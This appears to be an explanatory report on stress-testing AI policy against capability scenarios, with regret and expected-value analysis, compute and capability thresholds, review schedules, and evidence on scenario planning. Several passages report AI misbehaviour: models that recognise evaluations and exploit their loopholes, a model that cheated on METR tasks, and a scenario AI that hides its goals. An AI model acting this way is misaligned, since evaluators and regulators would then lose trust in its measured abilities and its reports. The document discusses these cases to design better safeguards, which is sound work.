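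Next, they check whether each assumption still holds in each scenario. In a stall, agents rarely do long jobs alone, so the approver can check every payment. In a slowdown there are more payments, but probably still few enough to check. If progress continues, one agent may run a month-long project and make hundreds of payments, more than the approver has time to check. If progress accelerates, the approver may have time but be unable to judge the payments. The UK government describes this problem in its Take-Off scenario, where people almost always approve AI recommendations they struggle to understand.

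Officials should record which assumption failed as well as the scenario, because they cannot work out what to change from "fails if progress accelerates" alone. If approvers lack time, the ministry could have them check a random sample of payments more carefully. If they do not understand what they are approving, it could cap the total an agent may spend, or have a second AI system from another supplier check the first.

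The revised rule then has to be tested against every scenario again, because a fix for one can cause harm in another. For example, a second AI system would be a poor safeguard in the stall scenario, where AI still invents facts.

Finally, officials choose signposts for the assumptions most likely to fail. The ministry could measure how long approvers spend on each payment, or plant false payments and count how many they catch. It should also decide in advance what result would make it switch to the revised rule, since a measure without a threshold is easy to ignore.

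The UK government's guide has six steps: ask, plan, test, consider, discuss and identify. They cover similar material in a different order, with signposts before the test. Officials using the guide also consider which scenario is best for their objective and whether people in other countries would agree. For example, a British official might worry most about cyberattacks in the Open Frontier scenario, while a country that cannot afford American AI might welcome that scenario's cheap models.

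### Backcasting and shocks

The UK government recommends three exercises, including stress testing and backcasting. In backcasting, officials sort the steps towards their preferred future into those that Britain controls and those it can only influence. Backcasting suits policies meant to change the trajectory, whereas stress tests against fixed scenarios work badly for them.

The third exercise is to add three types of shock. A policy that officials expect to work might fail. For example, governments and companies might agree on safety checks and then find that nobody can test a general-purpose system in all its uses. A trend that officials expect to continue might stop, as it would if the big technology companies fell behind the frontier and did not catch up. Or something unexpected might happen, possibly something welcome, such as every country supporting the same safety standards.

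The OECD's curves are smooth, so anyone who uses them has to add shocks. A useful one is a sudden halt in 2027 after rapid progress, which would test whether a government could stop paying for preparations it no longer needed.

### Robust choice, regret and expected value

Let *C*(*a*, *s*) be the cost of choosing option *a* if scenario *s* happens. Three common rules use these costs differently.

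A robust choice performs acceptably in every scenario, even if it is the best in none. Officials have to decide what counts as acceptable, and that decision can determine the result. If the standard is too low or too high, the options will all pass or all fail.

Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best available option for the same scenario:

*R*(*a*, *s*) = *C*(*a*, *s*) − min *C*(*b*, *s*), where the minimum is over all available options *b*

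The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. It needs no probabilities, but one extreme scenario can determine the choice, no matter how unlikely that scenario is.

The expected cost of option *a* is the sum of *p*(*s*) × *C*(*a*, *s*) over all scenarios, where *p*(*s*) is the probability of scenario *s* and *C*(*a*, *s*) is the cost of the option in that scenario. The expected value rule picks the option with the lowest expected cost. Because the rule takes likelihood into account, the quality of its result depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

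In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND argued that analysts should favour policies that do reasonably well in most possible futures and can adapt as evidence arrives, rather than look for the best policy for the most likely future. They wanted analysts to use computers to test policies against a very large number of possible futures. With David Groves, they developed this into robust decision making in a 2006 paper, using pollution control in the 21st century as the example. Analysts propose a policy, find the conditions under which it does badly, look for ways to hedge against those conditions, and repeat the process with the improved policy.

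This order helps when experts disagree about how fast AI will improve, because they may still agree on how fast it would have to improve for a plan to fail.

### A worked example: when to start building a safeguard

The costs in this example are invented. A government wants a safeguard ready by the time AI can do a month of human work, meaning a 50% time horizon of 167 hours. The safeguard takes 18 months to build. The government can start when the horizon reaches 12 hours (the early trigger) or 40 hours (the late trigger).

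Bengio and colleagues describe the general problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. In the example, each month without a needed safeguard is a loss of 1 unit, and each month that a finished safeguard goes unused is a loss of 0.1.

The horizon starts at 137 minutes and first doubles in seven months, as in the OECD's software curves. The formula for those curves gives the time between each trigger and the 167-hour level. On the "continue" curve, for example, going from 40 to 167 hours takes log₂(167/40) ≈ 2.06 doublings, or 14.4 months, so the safeguard would be 3.6 months late.

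| Trajectory | Months available, late trigger | Months available, early trigger | Cost, late trigger | Cost, early trigger | Regret, late trigger | Regret, early trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Never starts | Never starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slows | 49.5 | 74.7 | 3.15 | 5.67 | 0 | 2.52 |
| Continues | 14.4 | 26.6 | 3.57 | 0.86 | 2.71 | 0 |
| Accelerates | 8.8 | 17.9 | 9.16 | 0.06 | 9.10 | 0 |

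The largest regret is 9.10 for the late trigger and 2.52 for the early one, so the minimax regret rule picks the early trigger.

The expected value rule can favor the late trigger. With probabilities of 80% for the slowdown, 15% for continued progress and 5% for acceleration, the expected loss is 3.51 for the late trigger and 4.67 for the early one. The early trigger would greatly reduce the loss in the accelerated scenario, but that scenario is too unlikely here to outweigh the years the safeguard would sit idle in the slowdown.

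However, if continued progress stays three times as likely as acceleration, the late trigger has the lower expected cost only when the probability of a slowdown is above about 63%. Giving some probability to a stall would lower both expected costs without changing which is lower, because a stall reaches neither trigger.

The result also depends on the invented costs. The minimax regret rule would switch to the late trigger if an idle month cost more than about 0.36 units. That could happen if the safeguard were a heavy restriction on useful AI rather than, say, a team of inspectors waiting for work.

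The robustness of each trigger depends on the standard the government sets. If the safeguard can be at most one month late, the early trigger passes, because the delay is about two days in the worst case. If the government also limits the time the safeguard can sit unused to three years, the early trigger fails, because in the slowdown the safeguard sits unused for almost five. The late trigger meets the three-year limit but fails the one-month limit.

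### Revising the plan

When no option passes, officials can often find a better one by changing the plan. Suppose the 18 months consist of nine months of design and nine of construction, and a finished design costs nothing to keep. The government could then begin design at 12 hours and construction at 40.

In the accelerated scenario, the horizon grows from 12 hours to 40 hours in 9.1 months, so the design is ready just in time, but construction then finishes about five days late. The finished safeguard is idle for 5.4 months if progress continues and for 40.5 months if progress slows.

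| Trajectory | Cost, late trigger | Cost, early trigger | Cost, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | 3.15 | 5.67 | 4.05 |
| Continues | 3.57 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Accelerates | 9.16 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The largest regret of the two-stage plan is only 0.90. Under the earlier probabilities, which favoured waiting, its expected cost is 3.33, still lower than the late trigger's. Both rules now pick the same plan, so disagreement over the probabilities matters much less. In the slowdown, the plan still exceeds the three-year limit on idleness by about four and a half months, which the government might accept or avoid by setting the second trigger slightly higher.

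Adding the third option also changed the regret of the others. The late trigger's regret under continued progress rose from 2.71 to 3.02, although the trigger itself had not changed. Regret depends on the available options, so whoever chooses them can influence the result, for example by leaving out a cheap alternative.

The test so far used only a few curves, and the early trigger looks safe on all of them. An analyst using robust decision making would look for the point at which it fails. With a constant doubling time of *d* months, the horizon takes about 3.8*d* months to go from 12 hours to 167, so a safeguard started at the early trigger is late whenever *d* is below 4.7. The late trigger leaves only 2.06*d* months and fails whenever *d* is below 8.7.

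At METR's doubling time since 2023 of 131 days (about 4.3 months), the early trigger and the two-stage plan would both be more than a month and a half late. The OECD's curves don't show this delay because they all start from a slower pace. For the plan to work at the recent pace, a government would have to start earlier or build faster.

### Starting from the present level

A real test cannot start at 137 minutes, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February 2026. By that estimate, the early trigger has passed. If the government had done nothing by December, it would have lost ten months.

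| Path since February 2026 | Months left in December 2026 | Result of starting an 18-month build now |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | 30 | Idle for 12 months |
| Continues, doubling every 7 months | 17 | 1 month late |
| Accelerates | 13 | 5 months late |
| Continues, doubling every 131 days | 6 | 12 months late |

The result under a stall also changes. In the original example, a stall wasted no work because AI never reached either trigger. If AI stalls at its level of late 2026, a government that started building at 12 hours ends up with a safeguard for a capability that never arrives. The old baseline doesn't show this drawback of acting early.

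The uncertainty about the starting level matters just as much, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes both triggers. If the true horizon is at the low end, 5 hours, the government would have about seven months to spare, assuming a seven-month doubling time. If it is at the high end, 66 hours, AI would reach the 167-hour level around November 2026 with the same doubling time.

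The wording of a trigger can matter as much. In METR's June test, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached neither trigger if the analysts counted attempts in which it cheated as failures, and both if they left those attempts out. If they counted them as successes, the model had passed the level at which the safeguard was due.

ErnestScribbler finds that accounting for people's failed attempts raises AI time horizons by 28% to 47%. That alone would increase a measured horizon of 9 hours to about 12 or 13.

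Even a carefully worded trigger needs someone to measure whether AI has reached it. METR's results above 16 hours are too unreliable to show when AI reached 40 hours. METR also warns that its published results are not a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, publication may come much later, and METR doesn't evaluate some models at all. A government that relied on a voluntary programme like this could miss the model that reached its trigger.

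The doubling time is more robust than the horizon and helps a government estimate how many months remain, but the horizon's level determines whether to start. Naam's argument that the tasks AI can do are much shorter in real work than on benchmarks also affects the level. Judged by real work, a trigger based on benchmarks will probably come early, which is an acceptable error if lateness is ten times as bad as idleness.

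### Training-compute thresholds in law

Legislators have generally based their triggers on training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

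Compute is a practical trigger because developers know roughly how much a training run will use before it begins, and they do not have to agree on what the model can do. Compute has also been a fair guide to ability. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that larger models, more data and more compute produced 60% to 95% of the gains in predicting text from 2012 to 2023, with better algorithms producing the rest.

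In a stall, the thresholds would still cover the best models, but they might also cover a growing number of other models. Hardware performance per dollar rises by about 30% a year. If that continued, a training run of fixed size would cost about a quarter as much after five years, and many more developers could afford one. Regulators would have more paperwork to review, even though the most capable models had become no more dangerous. If a collapse in investment caused the stall, there would probably be fewer new developers.

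In a slowdown, the main problem is that more efficient algorithms would gradually give models below the threshold the capabilities that legislators originally wanted to cover. The frontier would move slowly enough for legislators to notice and respond.

If progress continues because developers keep quadrupling their training compute each year, frontier models will stay well above both thresholds. The tenfold difference between the European and Californian figures is only about 20 months of growth at that rate. The laws would still cover frontier models, but they would also cover models several years behind, so an agency would need another way to decide which models to examine first.

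Acceleration is the hardest case if it comes from better methods. Hobbs and colleagues describe a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, which human raters preferred to a predecessor 100 times its size. More recently, OpenAI marketed GPT-4.5 as its largest model and charged $150 per million output tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces), compared with $10 for the more capable GPT-5. The prices suggest but do not prove that GPT-5 is smaller, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-5. A threshold set between two such models would cover only the weaker one.

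Legislators anticipated some of this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, and change the threshold without a new act. The European Parliament and the member states have three months to object to a change, which they can extend to six. That is fast for legislation and would suit the first three trajectories, but on the OECD's accelerated curve, the horizon doubles more than twice in six months by 2029.

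The European duties also have a timing weakness, because they mainly concern models that companies put on the market, and in Take-Off the public gets systems about six months behind the frontier. California also requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These reports give the state some information about an acceleration inside a company, but only from the company's own account.

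The stress test therefore supports keeping compute thresholds as a first filter that is easy to apply. They also need a second trigger based on what models can do, and an agency able to test models that fall below the compute threshold.

### Developers' capability thresholds

AI companies have adopted that second kind of trigger. A company names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises certain safeguards once a model has it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of these commitments remain voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

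Several companies have already acted on an early trigger like the one in the worked example, without waiting for proof of danger. In 2025 they released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

In a stall, compute thresholds cover too many models. Capability thresholds avoid this problem because a model does not cross one merely by being expensive to train. But companies' existing safeguards must last for years while criminals learn to get around them. A framework that requires action only when a new model appears would not detect when those safeguards stop working, so it would also have to require regular tests of the safeguards on old models.

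A slowdown gives companies the most time to prepare for the next threshold, but it may also cut their funding, as in the UK's Slow Burn scenario. A promise to build a safeguard later is then only as reliable as the company's future budget, so companies that do the expensive work in advance do better on the test.

If progress continues, measurement becomes the most likely point of failure. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. This is the UK government's first type of shock, in which a check fails that everyone expected to work. A company can allow for this by acting at a score below the one it considers dangerous. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, includes tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the critical level.

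Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests what would happen if progress accelerated. The 2025 version of its policy included a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI development, for example by fitting two years of average past progress into one. When METR published its study of the company in November 2026, Zvi quoted METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, on her reading, Anthropic had apparently already crossed that threshold. But the study's estimate of a rough doubling had an interval of about 1.3 to 3, which is wide enough for a company to argue in good faith that it was still below the threshold and for a critic to argue just as reasonably that it was far above.

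The estimate also changed quickly. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. METR was measuring an acceleration that began in October 2025, so outsiders got a good estimate of it only about a year after it had started. Kinniment and colleagues published a separate set of tests that month, but they evaluated public models, and tests of public models cannot show whether a company's internal model has crossed a threshold.

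The promised response is another weak point. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI required safeguards for "critical" abilities even during development, but had not yet specified those safeguards. It said it would halt development of such a model until it had. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic similarly dropped its promise to pause on its own whenever its safeguards were not ready, in the third version of its policy in February 2026. That version also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

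Both companies can defend these changes, since a careful developer that stops while others continue may reduce the danger very little. But the frameworks therefore depend on either weak competition or similar restraint by competitors. These conditions are least likely under acceleration, because a small lead becomes more valuable. A government could fix this by making the thresholds and responses compulsory for every frontier developer, as Amodei's outline for legislation would. The government would also need access to internal models.

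### Fixed review dates

The simplest way to keep a rule up to date is to schedule reviews of it. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to review the act's lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses every year. The Commission must also evaluate the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change definitions such as "frontier model".

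The OECD's software curves show how much AI would change between reviews. The table gives the growth in the time horizon.

| Trajectory | First year from October 2025 | Year to mid-2030 | First four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | 3.0-fold | 1.5-fold | 19-fold |
| Continues | 3.3-fold | 3.3-fold | 116-fold |
| Accelerates | 3.4-fold | 59-fold | About 2,000-fold |

In the first year, capability would grow by about the same amount on all three curves, so an annual review is a fairly safe choice at the start, whatever officials believe about the future. By 2030, a year between reviews would be needlessly short for tracking capability in a slowdown and much too long in an acceleration. Four years is too long in either of the faster scenarios, at least for a rule that depends on what AI can do.

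In a stall, the curve stops after one doubling, and reviewers could concentrate on how people use AI. They would have the time and evidence to correct mistakes in the original rule. A government could also let a costly rule expire more safely than in the other scenarios, provided it could quickly restore the rule after a breakthrough.

A scheduled review only starts the process of changing a rule, and that process may be slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with no specific rules for general-purpose models, and the duties on those models began to apply more than four years later, in August 2025. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 170-fold in that time. An annual review therefore helps most when the reviewer can change the rule directly, as the Commission can with the compute threshold. California's department can only recommend changes,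 which the legislature then has to act on.

One alternative is to schedule reviews by progress instead of time. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment once effective compute had risen fourfold or six months' worth of post-training improvements had accumulated. At the growth rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a fourfold rise takes about seven months. It would take 11 months if spending stopped growing, and less than seven if research sped up, so the schedule adjusts without anyone having to identify the trajectory.

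Unlike a calendar date, such a schedule depends on measurements that companies mostly control and that may stop working as models improve. A legislature could combine the two by requiring a review after a fourfold rise or after 12 months, whichever came first. It could also let an agency tighten the rule for a limited period while the legislature considered a permanent change.

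## What past uses and studies show

Organisations have published few tests of AI policy against scenarios, and even fewer accounts of what they changed as a result. The UK government reports that departments use its scenarios widely, but it describes only one department's work in any detail. No ministry, central bank or regulator appears to have published a test of its own policies against the OECD's four trajectories. Most evidence on how scenarios affect decisions comes from experiments in other fields, such as transport and fisheries.

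### The UK health department

When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios, it assumed high AI capability, so it dropped the two slow scenarios and kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It also extended these three further into the future to make them more extreme.

Staff worked out what each scenario would mean for the health system, the care system, patients, the workforce and equity. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, people from the AI sector and other officials. They anonymised the transcripts and labelled passages by theme so they could compare what people said.

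These interviews tested the scenarios more than the policies. Interviewees judged whether each scenario was credible and complete, and described the risks and opportunities it might bring. The department used their answers to refine the scenarios. It wanted to stress-test its strategies, but the UK government has published only the method. The government has not reported how many people took part, which strategies failed in which scenario, or whether the department changed any strategies.

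The department wanted to explore how deeply the health system might adopt AI, but after it dropped the slow scenarios, adoption was high in all three that remained. In Slow Burn, one of the dropped scenarios, adoption is low, public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare, and many start-ups collapse after the market falls. A hospital could have used this scenario to plan for patients who refuse an AI diagnosis, or for a software supplier that goes bankrupt.

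The department also lost Open Frontier, where criminals adapt open-weight models for cyberattacks. Take-Off also has poor security, but its main danger is a leading AI system that hides its goals, and a hospital would need different defences against that. The department may have restored some of this variety when it rewrote the stories, but keeping Slow Burn as a fourth scenario would have been simpler.

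### The IMF's two adoption paths

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also assumed rapid progress in a December 2025 exercise for about 30 of its staff and 15 outside experts from institutions including the Federal Reserve Board and Google DeepMind. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes two scenarios in which AI reaches the level of human experts within five years. That timeline came from the heads of leading AI companies and was much faster than the median economic forecast.

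The scenarios differ in how quickly people adopt AI. In the baseline, regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and infrastructure slow adoption. In the "runaway" scenario, companies adopt AI quickly across the economy, and some operate with few or no employees. Six groups first discussed what would happen if governments changed nothing, then how governments might respond.

Participants thought the two paths would hurt different people. With slow adoption, licensing rules and unions would protect older workers, so young workers would bear more of the job losses. With fast adoption, mass unemployment could cause people to default on their loans and endanger banks. Rapid automation might also reduce the demand for migrants in rich countries, while slow and uneven automation might encourage displaced workers to move to countries that had not yet automated their jobs.

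Some recommendations held for both paths. Barhoumi and colleagues advise governments to avoid blunt taxes on robots, tax individuals' capital income more effectively and use AI to improve tax collection. They also recommend making benefits depend less on having a job. These recommendations are the participants' judgements after two discussion sessions, and nobody scored the policies against a stated standard.

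Like the UK's Augmented Growth scenario, the baseline already includes policies that a government might want to test. Many countries in the baseline adopt restrictive AI rules and strong job protection, even though the first session was supposed to assume no policy change.

In April 2026, Bo Li, a deputy managing director of the IMF, drew on the two paths when he advised governments to plan for more than one future. According to News Ghana, he warned them not to lock their policy "into one view" of how fast AI spreads or how capable it becomes. He wanted them to keep their options open and to consider unlikely but serious risks as well as the most likely outcome.

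Li's advice is broader than the exercise behind it, which varied the speed of adoption but held capability fixed. The IMF and the health department both examined how society would absorb very capable AI, but neither examined what would happen to its plans if such AI did not arrive. The OECD's stall and slowdown scenarios are best suited to testing this.

### Where university rules first fail

The most detailed published test of AI rules concerns universities. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) draws on 133 public documents from the five universities in Western Australia, including their rules on assessment, privacy, research and appeals. Poudyal fixed the documents, scenarios and scoring rules on 20 July 2026, before evaluating the cases, so that the results could not influence those choices.

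The 15 scenarios form five families, each covering one kind of activity at three levels of increasing AI autonomy. Under augmentation, the AI helps a person who stays in control. Under delegation, it does a limited task for a person who sets the goal and reviews the result. Under autonomous substitution, it has standing authority or acts across different settings with little review as it works. For example, a student might first use AI to help draft an assignment, then have it produce the assignment, and finally let it complete a whole semester's work.

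Checking 15 scenarios against five universities gives 75 cases. For each case, Poudyal scored the documents from 0 to 3 on six points:

- whether they recognise the situation
- whether someone has the authority to decide, with criteria for doing so
- whether the rules are compatible with one another
- whether the people affected have a procedure to follow
- whether there are safeguards for the main rights and risks
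- whether the university has a way to revise the rules

A high score on one point could not make up for a serious failure on another, so a university with good principles but nobody properly authorised to apply them would fail. A case could pass if the rules fully settled it, or if they gave a named person enough criteria and procedure to decide it, with a route for review or appeal. The table shows how many of the five universities passed at each step.

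| Family | Augmentation | Delegation | Autonomous substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Representing a student | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group work | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Research | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| AI with lasting memory or access to several systems | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All families (out of 25) | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Twenty cases passed and 55 did not. The universities could handle an AI system that remembered a student's work within one course, but none had a complete answer for one that built a profile across courses. The rules for representing a student failed even at the first step, where AI privately helps someone follow a lecture.

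Poudyal calls the first step with a serious failure the breakpoint. The breakpoint works well if rules that fail at one step also fail at every later one, but the assessment family is an exception. Four universities had a complete rule for AI-produced assignments (delegation), but only two had one for AI-assisted drafting (augmentation). At least one university therefore had its breakpoint at augmentation but passed at delegation. Misconduct rules probably already cover students who hand in work they did not do, whereas help with drafting requires someone to decide how much is too much. An official who tested policy against only the most advanced AI would miss such failures.

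The universities rarely lacked a responsible person. In 50 cases the documents named a role, such as a lecturer or committee, but gave too little guidance on how to decide. Missing safeguards were a problem in 19 cases, unrecognised situations in 15 and missing procedures in 13. The documents never directly contradicted each other. Poudyal therefore recommends connecting existing roles to criteria, procedures and appeals. This may require only cross-references and standard forms rather than a new policy.

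The result depends heavily on the cutoff for weak authority. All 50 cases with a serious failure had this problem, and in 30 of them it was the only serious failure. If Poudyal had accepted a generically named role as sufficient, only 20 cases would have had a serious failure. Poudyal also scored every case alone, so nobody knows whether a second person would have given the same scores. The documents do not show how staff behave in practice. A sensible dean might resolve many of these cases without a written rule, and some universities may have internal procedures that outsiders cannot see.

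The test suits rule-makers because it changes only what AI does within a familiar activity. Officials can see which change breaks a rule without having to imagine the economy of 2030 or agree on a doubling time. The scenarios also draw on present or emerging abilities, so most of the failures at augmentation and delegation need fixing on all four of the OECD's trajectories, including a stall. But the test holds everything outside the activity constant, so it would not show, for instance, that a university could no longer afford to review appeals because thousands of AI agents were filing them.

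### Whether scenarios change opinions

A scenario exercise can help a government only if it changes what people think, their new views change a policy, and the new policy turns out better. The evidence is strongest for the first step.

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied scenario planning in three workshops at American transport agencies. Experts such as company owners, transport executives and government planners judged real proposals for roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years, and the agencies told them that their advice would inform actual plans. In two of the workshops, the experts recommended for or against each investment and stated their confidence three times: before seeing any scenario, after a morning working with one, and after discussing them all.

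By the end, 55% of 343 judgements had changed at a state transport department and 69% of 285 had changed at an ocean port. Overall confidence stayed almost the same, moving from 81.1% to 81.4% at the port. Of two earlier experiments with students, one found that scenarios reduced confidence and the other found that they increased it.

The percentages may overstate the effect because they include judgements where only the expert's confidence changed. There was no control group, since the agencies needed everyone's advice. Some experts would probably have changed their answers anyway, either because they were asked twice or after a day of ordinary discussion with colleagues.

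Phadnis and colleagues assigned experts to scenarios at random within each type of organisation. When experts changed their judgement of a port investment after a single scenario, they tended to move towards their group's view of its usefulness in that scenario. Among these changed judgements, 63% became more favourable when the group had found the investment useful, compared with 47% overall. When the group had found it wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. This may be partly because the experts wanted to be consistent, having just voted on the same investments. But it suggests that a department that shows its officials only fast scenarios will make them keener on plans that suit fast AI.

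Scenarios were less likely to change the judgements that experts held most confidently. In both workshops, about 36% of those judgements changed after one scenario. At the state department, nearly 70% of the judgements held with less confidence changed.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. Its 27 experts chose between options that ranged from building specific projects to setting money aside for a type of infrastructure. The share of choices for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%. The second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%, but the most flexible gained only four percentage points. A stress test is meant to encourage this kind of shift, since flexible plans resemble the two-stage safeguard in the worked example.

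Controlled experiments have also found that scenario planning affects decisions. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, people may accept an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate but refuse it when told it has a 10% death rate. Scenario planning reduced the bias, and it improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people who have just done an elaborate exercise may well feel they decided carefully.

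The comparison most relevant to AI policy is between scenarios and forecasts. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using a decision tool that presented the uncertainty as either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, largely because it paid more attention to the worst cases. This attention helps a government that wants robustness, but could lead one that wants the lowest expected cost to overspend on unlikely outcomes.

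Calling a scenario plausible may stretch people's thinking less than intended. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) found that participants understood "plausible" and "probable" in much the same way. Officials who read the OECD's "plausible" as "probable" may ignore the trajectories they think unlikely.

### Whether policies change

There is much less evidence that scenario exercises change what organisations do. In *Looking back on looking forward*, the European Environment Agency (EEA) reviewed evaluations of scenario work in environmental policy. The EEA found that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if the information is irrelevant, if the people who matter do not support the work, or if the work is not an established part of the organisation. It also found a shortage of research on the subject.

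Published cases probably give too favourable an impression, because consultants have much more reason to write about a workshop that transformed a company than about one that was soon forgotten. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* argues that the literature has many apparent success stories but surprisingly few rigorous evaluations, and proposes studying failures instead.

*Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful scenario exercise with a failed one. It concludes that interviews before an exercise can help show whether an organisation is ready to act on it. It attributes failure to strategic inertia, in which managers defend a failing strategy, put off difficult choices or leave them to someone else. Two cases cannot establish how common this is, but before spending a day testing a rule, a finance ministry could use such interviews to find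 out whether anyone has the authority and the will to change it.

No published policy change has been attributed to any of the three AI exercises above. They may still have had an effect, since officials often keep advice to ministers confidential and the university study is only a few months old. But the UK government first developed its AI scenarios in 2023, and one published example of a policy it revised because of them would be more persuasive than its statement that departments use them widely.

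### Whether the changed policies do better

The best-known success story for scenario planning is Royal Dutch Shell's response to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. This is a single case, and cases in which companies imagined the wrong crisis do not become well known. By 1981, 38% of the 1,000 largest American companies reported using scenarios.

A 2001 field study found that companies using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable than those that did not. Phadnis and colleagues point out that successful companies may simply be more likely to have the time and money for scenario planning. They also explain that better evidence is hard to obtain because companies rarely publicise how they plan, each team runs its exercises differently, and the outcome of a decision depends on many things besides how people made it.

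Laboratory experiments can avoid some of these problems. In *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024), people played a business game over many rounds in which an established strategy stopped working. Players who had imagined several futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. Imagining these futures helped less if the old strategy had worked very well for a player, much as scenarios had less effect on the most confident transport experts.

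This is the closest research has come to showing that scenarios improve results, but players had to change course to win the game. The result therefore does not show whether scenarios help people recognise when to change or just make them readier to do so. The difference matters for AI policy because a government that abandoned a sound rule after every vivid workshop would do worse than one that kept it.

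Scenario use in AI policy could provide better evidence sooner than it did in transport, because the OECD's AI scenarios end in 2030 rather than 30 years from now. A government could ask several teams of officials to draft the same AI rule, randomly assigning each team to use the four trajectories, a single forecast or no special material. Reviewers who did not know what each team had used could compare the drafts immediately and again in 2030. But they would see how the rules performed in only one future, so a draft that sensibly included protection against an acceleration might look wasteful after a slowdown.
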